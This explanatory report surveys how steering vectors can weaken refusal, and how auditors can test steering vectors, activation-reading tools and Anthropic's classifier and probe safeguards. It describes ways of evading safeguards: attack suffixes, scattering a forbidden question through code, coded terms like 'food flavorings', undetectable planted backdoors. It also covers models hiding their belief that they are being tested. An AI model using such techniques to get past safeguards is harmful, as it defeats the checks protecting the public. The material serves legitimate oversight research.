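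No laboratory is publicly known to use steering vectors as a safety control in a released product, though a company could do so without announcing it. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, writes that inconsistent effects and poor performance in new contexts hinder wide adoption. Some released systems, such as Anthropic's linear probes, read activations, but reading them doesn't change what the model computes. Researchers also use steering to personalize models and reduce bias, and a vector added for such a purpose can weaken a model's safety training, so steering still matters to overseers of other controls.

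### A name is a hypothesis

Developers name a vector after the examples they built it from. Those examples show only that the vector points from one set of activations towards another, and the two sets may differ in something besides the trait. Even if the vector tracks the trait perfectly, the model may not use that direction to produce the behaviour. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) cites earlier work that treats such directions as hypotheses, which researchers must confirm by showing that the direction causes the behaviour.

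Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested whether vectors built for traits not explicitly tied to refusal also change how models respond to harmful requests. The traits included self-awareness, openness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and opposition to LGBTQ rights. The researchers applied the vectors to six models with between 3 and 32 billion weights, at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They gave each model 100 harmful requests in plain form, and again with each of two simple additions that discourage refusal. Another language model judged whether each response was unsafe. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe response, which is the missed-attack rate of the model's own refusals.

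With plain requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With the additions, some vectors raised it by as much as 57 points and others lowered it by as much as 50. It was hard to predict a vector's effect from its name. Steering towards self-awareness made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, while steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them harder to attack. Steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made models refuse more, and in the Qwen models it also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests.

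### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues found a better predictor in the vectors' geometry. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the two-dimensional example, if the refusal direction is r = (1, 0), its dot product with v = (−0.3, 0.95) is −0.3. The length of v is very nearly 1, so the cosine is about −0.30.

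Suppose a harmful request produces the activations (0.5, 0.2), whose component along the refusal direction is 0.5. Adding v at a strength of 1.5 gives (0.05, 1.625). The developer wanted only to increase self-awareness, but this also removes almost all of the refusal component. At a strength of −1.5, that component would rise to 0.95, and the model might refuse harmless requests as well.

For each real vector, Li and colleagues measured how fast attack success changed with strength, then compared this with the vector's cosine. In five of the six models, the cosine explained at least 85 per cent of the variation between vectors. They reported this analysis in detail for the attack with the clearest effect:

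| Model | Variation explained by the cosine | Average change in attack success from steering | The same, after removing the refusal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 2% | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Llama 7B | 87% | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Gemma 7B | 87% | 5.6 points | 4.7 points |
| Qwen 7B | 85% | 13.5 points | 11.2 points |
| Qwen 14B | 91% | 20.6 points | 17.4 points |
| Qwen 32B | 88% | 12.7 points | 10.2 points |

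The smallest model doesn't fit this pattern. Steering hardly changed its attack success rate, so there was little variation to explain, though Llama 7B also changed little and still fits. Among the Qwen models, the relation between cosine and attack success grew steeper with model size. A 0.1 lower cosine went with an extra 13 points of attack success per unit of steering strength in the 7B model and an extra 19 in the 32B model. An overlap that looks negligible could therefore matter more in a larger model.

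### Repairing a vector

If the overlap causes the harm, removing it should help. The standard repair subtracts the component of v that lies along r:

v − (v·r)r

In the example, v·r is −0.3, so the repair subtracts (−0.3, 0) from v and leaves (0, 0.95). Adding this to the harmful request's activations at a strength of 1.5 gives (0.5, 1.625), which leaves the refusal component unchanged at 0.5.

The repair did much less in real models, as the last column of the table shows. Averaged over plain requests and both attacks, it reduced the change in attack success by 11 to 25 per cent, depending on the model. So although the cosine predicts the harm well, it does not account for most of it.

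Li and colleagues suggest two reasons. Later layers of the model may recreate the component that the repair removed, and refusal may depend on several directions. Suppose that refusal in the example also depends on a second direction, (0.8, −0.6). The original v has a dot product of −0.81 with this direction, and the repaired vector still has one of −0.57, so the repaired vector would still suppress refusal.

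Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, therefore used optimization to find the direction to remove. Their method is CAST, short for Constrained Ablation for Safe Steering (an older steering method has the same name). It removes a candidate direction from the vector and measures three effects:

1. On harmful requests, it compares how likely the steered and unsteered models are to begin with typical refusal words.
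2. On questions about the trait, it measures how far the output has moved from what the original vector produced.
3. On harmless requests, it checks whether refusal words have become more likely.

An algorithm then adjusts the direction to restore refusals of harmful requests while keeping the other two effects within limits. Whenever a candidate direction exceeds a limit, the algorithm gives that limit more weight in the next step.

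Li and Kasneci tested three vectors on three models, with plain harmful requests and six kinds of attack, three of which they had not used in the optimization. At a strength of 1, the attack success rates were:

| | Qwen 7B, average | Qwen 7B, worst | Qwen 14B, average | Qwen 14B, worst | Llama 8B, average | Llama 8B, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 43.5% | 9.0% | 20.6% | 1.5% | 4.7% |
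| Original vector | 35.0% | 63.5% | 26.8% | 59.5% | 12.5% | 51.2% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 61.4% | 18.8% | 35.9% | 10.8% | 51.4% |
| CAST | 15.7% | 29.5% | 7.5% | 20.3% | 2.3% | 8.3% |

The standard repair barely improved the worst case on two of the three models. CAST made both Qwen models at least as resistant as they were without steering, but made Llama slightly less resistant. The repaired vectors kept most or all of the intended effect, with per-model averages between 88 and 113 per cent. False refusals of borderline harmless requests rose by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered model.

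These are good results, but for three vectors that Li and Kasneci chose because they steer reliably. The results also depend on the limits. When the researchers dropped both in one test on Llama, false refusals rose by 50 points. The direction that CAST removes is also a learned list of numbers, so a reviewer has to test the repaired vector like any other.

In the Llama results, adding the original vectors at a strength of 1.5 raised the success of one attack by 30 points, and subtracting them at the same strength raised it by 24. The straight-line relation that Li and colleagues found would lead a reviewer to expect opposite effects, so a reviewer who tested only one sign could wrongly assume that the other was safe.

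### Vectors that work backwards

A vector can also have the opposite of the effect it is named for. Torop and colleagues studied vectors in attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one word to another. They used three models with 7 to 14 billion weights and five concepts: truthfulness, refusal, wealth-seeking, short-sightedness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction).

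They first measured how well each vector detects its concept. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher along the vector than a text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then added and subtracted each vector at many strengths and recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. In every combination of model and concept, they found vectors that detected the concept well but suppressed it when added. One Qwen vector for wealth-seeking had a detection score of 0.97, but adding more of it made the model choose wealth-seeking answers less often.

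Refusal was one of the five concepts, so a developer could install a "refusal" vector with an excellent detection score and make the model comply more. The study doesn't establish how often this would happen, because Torop and colleagues picked the three strongest inverted vectors for each combination, 45 in all, to show that such vectors exist.

They also devised a way to find the correct sign without generating any text. It adds the vector in one head and measures the response of later heads that also detect the concept. The vector probably works as named if those heads register more of the concept, and is probably inverted if they register less. Of 90 vectors, half of them inverted, this check classified 82 per cent correctly.

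The researchers then applied the check to an established method that steers many heads at once with the same sign. Reversing the heads that the check flagged improved the result in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9 and 138 per cent. All three failures were on Qwen. An error rate of 18 per cent is tolerable when a developer is adjusting many heads and will test the result afterwards. It is too high for approving a single vector, because the developer can test that directly by adding the vector and observing the model.

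### Why beating random directions proves little

Developers often support a vector's name by showing that it changes the behaviour more than random vectors of the same length do. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) shows why this is weak evidence that the effect is specific to the named concept.

In a space with many dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to any given vector. The cosine between them is typically about 1 divided by the square root of the number of dimensions, or about 0.014 in Qwen3-14B, the model that Luo and colleagues used. A comparison with random directions therefore shows only that the named vector does better than directions almost unrelated to it, and does not test it against moderately similar ones.

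Luo and colleagues compared a vector meant to reduce sycophancy with 960 others. A third were random. Another third were combinations of the eight directions along which the model's activations vary most. They built the rest from the same pairs of examples as the real vector, but swapped the two members of randomly chosen pairs before averaging. They scaled every vector to change the model's output on neutral prompts by about the same amount, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

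| Cosine with the real vector | Average effect, as a share of the real vector's |
|---|---|
| About 0 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

None of the 320 random directions matched the real vector's effect, so the vector easily passed the usual test. But vectors with a cosine of 0.30 to it, more than 70 degrees away, had almost three-quarters of its effect. Many quite different directions would therefore have been given the same name. The table pools three kinds of vector and covers one behaviour in one layer of one model, so the exact shares may differ elsewhere.

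The vectors built from swapped pairs were a harder test, and the real vector failed the preset threshold. Four of the 320 swapped-pair vectors had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four closely resembled it, with cosines above 0.80. The result leaves open whether the effect is specific to sycophancy, because the comparison vectors often contained much of what they were meant to exclude.

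Luo and colleagues learned more when they changed the questions. A less sycophantic model should correct users who are wrong while still agreeing with users who are right, so the researchers wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one from a mistaken user and one from a correct user. They tested two models and scored each in two ways. In all four cases the vector improved the answers to mistaken users, but in three of them it worsened the answers to correct users, so the "anti-sycophancy" vector seemed to be making the models contradict people.

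The result also depended on how the researchers measured it. The one success in that test was with Qwen3-14B. When people rated free-form answers instead, Qwen showed no clear improvement with mistaken users. The other model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, gave them the correct fact 17 points more often and did no worse with correct users.

### Tools that translate activations into words

An overseer might prefer to ask a language model what a vector means. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained to answer such questions. Each oracle is a copy of the model under study with some extra training. Its prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and a row of placeholders. The system scales the studied activations to the size of the oracle's own and adds them at the placeholders. The oracle then answers in ordinary language.

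The training used about a million examples of three tasks. In one, the oracle received activations from a conversation and answered questions about the model's system prompt. In another, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the third, it predicted the words that came before or after the passage the activations came from. An overseer will mostly ask questions without known answers, unlike those in all three training tasks.

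Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested the oracles on models in which researchers had planted secrets. Twenty models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that examines a model's internals. For models following hidden instructions, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent. On one of the three kinds of secret, methods that used only ordinary prompts did better than the oracle.

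An oracle might also succeed just by reconstructing the text the model had read. To rule this out, the researchers taught models facts about 100 invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name. Oracles for the open models got about 14 per cent of the facts right, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35 per cent. The open models answered more than 80 per cent correctly when asked directly. Some of that knowledge may not have been in the activations the oracle received, but an overseer relying on the oracle would have missed most of it.

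The oracles often guess wrong, and they weren't trained to express uncertainty, so a wrong answer can look like a right one. They can also identify what a model was trained on without revealing that something is wrong with it. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, then gave the oracle the difference between each model's activations before and after training. The oracle's answers helped an automated investigator identify the subject, but on average didn't help it notice that anything was wrong.

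*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a model together. One copy turns activations into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals. A description that omits something important should make the rebuilding worse, but training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. Anthropic used the tool before it released Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested without saying so. The researchers confirmed their findings with independent methods, and an overseer would need to do the same.

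*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the view of Anthropic's interpretability team as of December 2026. The team has moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards work that can improve safety within about 18 months. It is concerned that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitoring only the written text will miss more. Translating activations into words has worked well enough for Anthropic to base production monitors on it, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

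Even a correct translation of a steering vector describes only what the vector resembles. Torop and colleagues' inverted vectors, for example, resemble one thing and do the opposite. A translation can suggest what to test for, but auditors have to add the vector to the model to see its effect.

### Tests an auditor should ask for

The auditor needs the steering vector, the layer and strength at which the system applies it, and the rule for when it does so. If a classifier decides when to steer, the tests have to cover the classifier and the vector together. Luo and colleagues recommend setting the strength on neutral prompts before anyone sees results on the target behaviour, because a developer could otherwise try many strengths and report only the one with the best results.

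A quick calculation can help reject weak vectors early. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) divides the squared length of v by the total variance of the activations within the two sets of examples. The ratio is high when the sets are far apart and each is compact. Across six models and 38 datasets, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how well the vector worked, so it accounts for somewhat more than half of the variation in performance. A low ratio is a reason to doubt a vector, but inverted vectors can also separate their examples well, so a high ratio is no reason to approve one.

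The developer should then show the vector's effect at several strengths, both positive and negative, and on individual inputs as well as on average. Braun reports that a vector with a good average effect can have no effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others. Earlier work that Torop and colleagues cite found that the share of inputs moving the wrong way ranged from 3 to 50 per cent. The auditor of a safety control should see those inputs, because an attacker may find them too.

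To support the claim that the vector does what its name suggests, the developer should compare it with related directions as well as random ones, and report each direction's cosine similarity to the real vector. The auditor should also ask for paired questions, like those about mistaken and correct users. For a refusal vector, each pair could be two requests that share alarming words, only one of which asks for something harmful.

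Side effects need separate tests. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) assembled 17 datasets for this purpose in *SteeringControl*. They steered models on harmful content, bias or false statements, then measured changes in other behaviour, such as sycophancy and moral judgement. When they tested five steering methods on two models, both the benefits and the side effects depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour. Results from another model are therefore a poor substitute for tests on the model in use.

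Above all, the auditor should insist on testing the steered model under attack. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, applied five steering methods to four models to reduce false refusals. They tested general ability and refusal of harmful requests, both plain and under attack. The training examples or the method itself explicitly protected refusals of harmful requests. This mostly worked on plain requests, where the share of safe responses changed by between −10 and +5 points. Under attack, the share fell in every case, by 5 to 30 points. For the larger Llama model, steered with a simple difference of averages, it fell from 97 to 93 per cent on plain requests and from 55 to 27 per cent under attack.

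## Classifiers and probes whose policy lies in their weights

Unlike steering vectors, classifiers and probes already protect commercial products. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against weapons misuse, date from 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues presented their successor in 2026. Anthropic has described them in enough detail to trace the steps from a written policy to the decision to block a message. The control can depart from the policy at every step, and an overseer needs a different record to notice each departure.

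### From rules to examples

The written policy is a constitution, a set of rules about what the model may and may not help with. In Anthropic's example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Anthropic uses these rules to generate synthetic conversations labeled harmful or harmless, then trains a language model to predict the labels, so the resulting classifier doesn't apply the rules directly.

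The examples may cover the rules unevenly, with thousands for one rule and only a few for another. If the harmful examples happen to share a feature, such as being in English, the classifier may learn that feature as part of the policy. An auditor should ask for the training set, with the rule behind each example, the number of examples for each rule, and the results of a check in which people compared a random sample with the constitution.

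Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company revised a classifier that blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 with this classifier in June 2026, and the system passed blocked requests to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Over several weeks the company rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, developed new training data and retrained the classifier. After these changes, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent in the company's tests.

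So revising the text can greatly change the control's behaviour. But the 85 per cent figure covers all fallbacks, and the announcement gives no matching figure for harmful requests. Anthropic says only that it verified the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful content and on research that could be used for good or harm. An overseer would want both versions of the constitution and the test messages on which the old and new classifiers disagree.

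The labels need checking too. For the probe in their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the labels from the synthetic data with scores from another Constitutional Classifier. These soft labels carry more information, because an exchange can be scored 0.6 instead of just harmful or harmless. But a probe trained on them learns to imitate the classifier, including its mistakes. If the classifier wrongly treated every question about fermentation as suspicious, the probe would probably do the same. The original labels worked about as well in these experiments, but an auditor should still ask what produced each label, and test the probe on exchanges labelled by people who consulted the constitution.

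### Judging the answer together with the request

The earlier system used one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer. Attackers found ways to make the request and the answer each look harmless. They could scatter the pieces of a forbidden question through a long computer program and ask the model to assemble and answer it. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings".

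Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier. It scores the request alone, then repeatedly scores the request and response together as the model writes. An answer about food flavourings looks harmless unless it is read with a request that makes "food flavourings" a code for something else.

The researchers made the rules harder to evade without changing the constitution or training a new classifier. They gave their existing request classifier the answer as well as the request. This cut the rate at which paid attackers found serious weaknesses by about half, but used 50 per cent more computing than the earlier system.

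An overseer needs a record of exactly what text each classifier receives, including how much of a long conversation. For example, when Cunningham and colleagues compared probes and classifiers, they cut the test conversations to 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so their results can't show what happens in longer conversations.

### A cheap first stage

To reduce compute, the researchers used the two-stage arrangement, called a cascade. In their first cascade, the screening classifier was a language model about a third the size of the second classifier, and it escalated roughly 10 per cent of traffic. The first stage therefore used about 33 per cent of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything, and the second stage used about 10 per cent. The first stage accounted for more than three-quarters of the cascade's compute, and a linear probe could remove nearly all of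 that share.

Linear probes started out as a way for researchers to find out what information a model's activations contain. As *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts, researchers have since adapted them into safety monitors. A probe is cheap because the protected model has already computed the activations. At each token t, Anthropic's probe computes

p = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations from all the model's layers at that token, W holds one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The function σ turns z = W·ψ + b into a score, using the formula from the two-input classifier. In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe has 188,416 weights and needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token.

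A single odd token could trigger such a probe, so Cunningham and colleagues average z over the last 16 tokens during training. If one token has a z of 8 and the other 15 have −2, the average is about −1.4 and the score is 0.20, well below a threshold of 0.5. Without averaging, that token alone would score above 0.99. However, averaging can also make the probe miss a harmful passage of only a few tokens. Of the window lengths the researchers tried, about 16 worked best.

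The probe was trained with a 16-token average of z, but the deployed version uses a running average, which moves part of the way towards each new z, because this requires storing only one number. Suppose that z has been −2 for a while and then jumps to 2. The 16-token average rises above zero at the ninth new token, while a running average that gives each new value a weight of one-eighth (an invented figure) rises above zero at the sixth. The two rules can therefore stop an answer at different points or give different results for a short passage. The researchers tested the probe with the running average but didn't train it that way. The constitution doesn't cover any of this, so an auditor would need the deployed code and its settings.

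Training also has to deal with labels that apply to a whole exchange. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one may go on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the shared paragraph. The researchers avoid this by giving each position t a weight in the loss:

weight of position t = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / (sum of e^(z̄/τ) over all positions)

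Here z̄ is the averaged z, and τ, which is set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest values. If an exchange has three positions with averages of −3, −3 and 2, the last gets about 99 per cent of the weight. The probe can therefore score the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless with little effect on the loss. A confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange produces a large loss, which suits a system where one alarm blocks the rest of the answer.

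### Combining the two scores

When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system runs a second-stage classifier, which Anthropic trained from a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The final value is

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −1, z_final is 0.65, which corresponds to a score of 0.66. The two make fairly different mistakes. On recorded attacks, their scores agreed less than those of two language-model classifiers did, and the combination stopped more attacks than either did alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best mixture for each pair on the same attacks they used to report the results, which tends to inflate the results. For the probe and classifier, though, a half-and-half mixture did almost as well.

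The classifier's score counts only if the probe escalates the exchange. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probe escalates anything it scores above zero and gives a dangerous exchange −0.5. The classifier would have given it 4, and the combined score of 0.82 would have been enough to block it, but the classifier never runs. To find such cases, a company could later run the classifier on a random sample of exchanges that the probe passed and record how many the combined score would have blocked.

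### The threshold and the traffic it refuses

Cunningham and colleagues mostly set thresholds in their experiments by the refusal rate on WildChat. For the first stage of the earlier cascade, they instead chose a threshold that flagged the vast majority of known attacks. Both methods are reasonable, but neither comes from the constitution, which does not specify the confidence required to block a message.

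Controls with equal refusal rates on one collection can also differ in how often they refuse other requests. With its threshold set on WildChat in this way, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did. The overall refusal rate wouldn't show this difference, which would be noticeable to users such as chemistry teachers. The record for this step should therefore include refusal rates by subject and type of user, and the name of whoever accepted them.

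The final system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent comes from a shadow deployment on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, the system scores traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of the traffic.

Setting this rate against the 2025 version's 0.38 per cent makes the improvement look larger than another comparison in the same paper, which includes Anthropic's own rebuilt version of the earlier system:

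| System | Computing cost, relative to the rebuilt earlier system | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, rebuilt | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

On these figures, refusals fell by about a third rather than 87 per cent, and the final system refused more than the two designs before it. The systems guarded different models at different times, so differences in traffic may explain some of this. The saving in computing is much clearer, as the final system uses about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. According to Anthropic, it would add roughly 1 per cent to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, while the 2025 version added 23.7 per cent.

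Anthropic's public summary also describes the 0.05 per cent as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", although the figure includes justified refusals. To measure false refusals, someone would have to decide which of the refused queries were harmless.

### What has changed since

Later Anthropic models use more classifiers on more subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a report published with the model, lists new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, for attempts to copy the model's abilities, and for work that would speed up frontier AI development. Anthropic also kept the older classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. When the model launched, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5 per cent of sessions involved a fallback. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05 per cent, because a session can contain many queries and the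 new classifiers are designed to cover much more.

Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers deliberately block some requests that the company believes are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that this "safety margin" is meant to ensure that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still finds nothing dangerous. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. An overseer who compared the blocked messages with a list of harmful activities would find many apparent errors that the company had intended. Unless the margin is described in writing, nobody outside the company can tell a deliberate refusal from a mistake.

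The same announcement describes a change prompted by an attack rather than a text. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic mentions no change to a written rule. Someone who monitored only the policy text might have missed the change, even though programmers were getting more refusals.

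Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the two-stage design had spread to cybersecurity by September 2026, with a probe that escalates anything that looks related to cybersecurity. To train these classifiers, Anthropic started with exchanges that broke its rules, altered them to resemble the attacks that worried it most, and repeatedly added new attacks from automated red-teaming. An overseer may learn more about the policy such a classifier enforces from the collected attacks than from the rules.

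Anthropic changed a rule for Fable 5.1. The model may look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly helps defenders, but not in compiled programs, where attackers benefit more. To check that the classifiers followed this distinction, the company sampled real traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged and had a language model grade it. Fable 5.1 blocked less of the defensive work than Fable 5 had. However, the sample could not include relevant exchanges that the probes did not flag.

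A newer method could help find misuse that classifiers miss. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude rates each conversation after it has responded, giving the type of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. On Fable 5, this flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. That rate would be far too high for blocking messages but may be acceptable for choosing which ones to examine. The method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. However, it is another learned control, and the 78 per cent measures agreement with a classifier that can be wrong.

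Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, keeps strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). With several versions a year, test results can easily stay in use after the classifier they describe has been replaced. An Anthropic report on the company's weapons safeguards covers large-scale red-teaming of earlier classifier versions and tests of the classifiers it was about to release in separate sections. Overseers should expect the same separation everywhere, with every result tied to a particular set of weights.

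### What opening the weights can show

An auditor with the probe's file can list every weight, but even the largest may mean little. A large weight has almost no effect if the activation it multiplies barely varies. Quite different weights can also produce the same behaviour on ordinary messages.

Suppose two activations are always equal on ordinary text. The pairs of weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (5, −3) then contribute the same amount to the score of every ordinary message. If an unusual message makes the first activation 1 and the second 0, the pairs contribute 2, 1 and 5. Training on ordinary messages gives no evidence about which pair handles the unusual one correctly. This difference could be important because attackers look for unusual messages. An auditor can't find it by looking at the weights without knowing which activations normally move together.

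The file still lets an auditor confirm that the company is running the approved weights, threshold and mixing formula. Because the probe is a weighted sum, the auditor can also divide any score exactly among the model's layers and see at which token the average crossed the threshold. That shows where in a conversation the alarm arose, but not which rule the user broke. The second-stage classifier has billions of weights in many layers, and nobody can divide its score this simply.

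An auditor can also treat the probe's weights as a direction and compare it with others, as researchers do with steering vectors. If the direction for "harmful chemistry" closely resembled one for chemistry in general, the auditor would have reason to suspect the probe reacts to the subject rather than the danger. The higher flag rate on harmless science makes this worth checking in Anthropic's case. The comparison wouldn't confirm the suspicion, so the auditor would then test it with pairs of harmless and harmful requests on the same subject.

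A probe's weights also depend on the model that supplies the activations. Anthropic's production probe used activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same weights attached to another model would be a different control, probably a useless one. Correct weights also don't guarantee a correct system. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through however good the classifier was, and they recommend testing the whole system end to end.

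Someone might also tamper with a classifier. Theoretical work shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant flaws in a model that no practical inspection of its weights would find.

### Proving something about the weights

Another way to use the weights without interpreting them is to prove mathematically how a classifier will behave. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that a classifier would block everything in a defined harmful region. They trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. BERT and GPT-2 are small and old, while Llama is closer in size to classifiers in commercial use.

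Each classifier turns a text into a final list of activations, then computes a weighted sum and a score, just as a probe does. The researchers ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier and recorded this list for each text as a point. They defined harm as the smallest box that contained all 10,000 points, after rotating the axes to make the box fit more tightly.

Checking the whole box requires only one calculation. Where a weight is positive, the lowest value of that activation gives the lowest score, and where it is negative, the highest value does. So the lowest z anywhere in the box is

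z_min = (sum over the activations of the smaller of wᵢlᵢ and wᵢuᵢ) + b

where wᵢ is the weight of activation i, and lᵢ and uᵢ are the lower and upper edges of the box. If the score for z_min is above the threshold, the classifier blocks every point in the box, including points that nobody has tested.

Suppose a classifier has weights of 1.2 and −0.7 and a constant of −0.4, and the harmful texts have a first activation between 0.8 and 1.5 and a second between 0 and 0.6. Then z_min is 1.2 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.14, so the lowest score in the box is 0.53. At a threshold of 0.5, this proves that the classifier blocks the whole box. If another harmful text lies at (1.5, 1.0), the classifier blocks it too, with a score of 0.67. But expanding the box to include it adds a corner at (0.8, 1.0), where the score is only 0.47. The proof then fails because of a corner that contains no harmful text,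 even though the classifier still blocks every text.

The boxes failed for all three classifiers at every threshold tested. They also failed when Kezins and colleagues grouped similar texts and drew a smaller box around each group. The researchers conclude that every classifier has verifiable "safety holes".

The single boxes failed partly because of empty corners, but also because some of the 10,000 texts scored far below the thresholds, with minimum scores of 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama. Any box that contains such a text must fail, so for the single boxes the proof added nothing to what an ordinary test on the same texts would have shown. The smaller boxes are harder to interpret because the grouping method can leave out unusual texts, so these minimum scores don't show that any particular box contains a low-scoring text.

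The researchers also modelled the harmful texts as a Gaussian mixture, which is one or more bell-shaped clouds of points. The z values from each cloud follow a bell curve, whose average and spread give the share of the cloud above the threshold. For example, if the average is 1.2, the standard deviation is 1 and the threshold is a score of 0.5 (a z of 0), then 88 per cent of the cloud is above it. The table compares the results with the errors on 200 test texts, calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall that the researchers report.

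| Classifier | Threshold | Harmful texts missed, of 100 | Harmless texts blocked, of 100 | Share of the harmful cloud above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 14 | 6 | 55% |
| BERT | 0.13 | 0 | 59 | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 15 | 25 | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 0 | 83 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0 | 3 | 80% |

BERT's perfect result depends on a threshold at which it blocks 59 of 100 harmless texts. At the thresholds that best balance the two kinds of error, GPT-2 has the highest share in the last column, so an overseer who ranked the three by the certificate alone would choose it, even though it makes the most mistakes on real texts and Llama makes the fewest.

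Part of the trouble is that the regions don't match harmful text very well. Kezins and colleagues built the regions from 9,900 texts and tested them on 100 other toxic texts and 100 harmless ones. GPT-2's single box contained 83 per cent of the new toxic texts, but also many of the harmless ones. Llama's contained only 23 per cent of the toxic texts, and several smaller boxes raised this to 28 per cent at most. A looser kind of cloud contained up to 97 per cent for Llama, but the researchers found that the looser clouds were generally less precise.

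They attribute Llama's low figure to how widely it spreads harmful texts across its activations. But the number of activations alone would cause much of the problem. Llama's final list has 4,096 of them, and a new text falls outside the box if even one of them is outside its earlier range. The chance of this is about 2 in 9,901 for each activation, so if the activations were independent, more than half of new texts would fall outside the box even if they were of exactly the same kind as the old ones.

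The definition of harm is also open to question. The classifiers learned from one set of labelled texts and the researchers built the regions from another, so some of the gaps may come from differences in labelling. In one of the missed examples they print, the prompt is a list of sexist remarks and the model's response rambles about local news articles. Analysing the weights can't settle whether a filter should block that exchange, because that is a question of policy. The regions also cover only toxicity, not weapons or self-harm.

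Even a successful proof would apply only to the classifier's last step. The earlier layers determine which activations a text produces, and an attacker who rewords a harmful request may move it out of the certified region. The researchers also can't turn a failing point back into a text, so a developer may know that a gap exists without knowing which messages would get through it.

The calculation takes little compute, though, and would also work on a linear probe's score for a single token, which has the same form. A developer who offers such a proof should also report what share of new harmful texts fall inside the certified region. Even if Llama's single box had passed, the proof would have covered fewer than a quarter of the new harmful texts.

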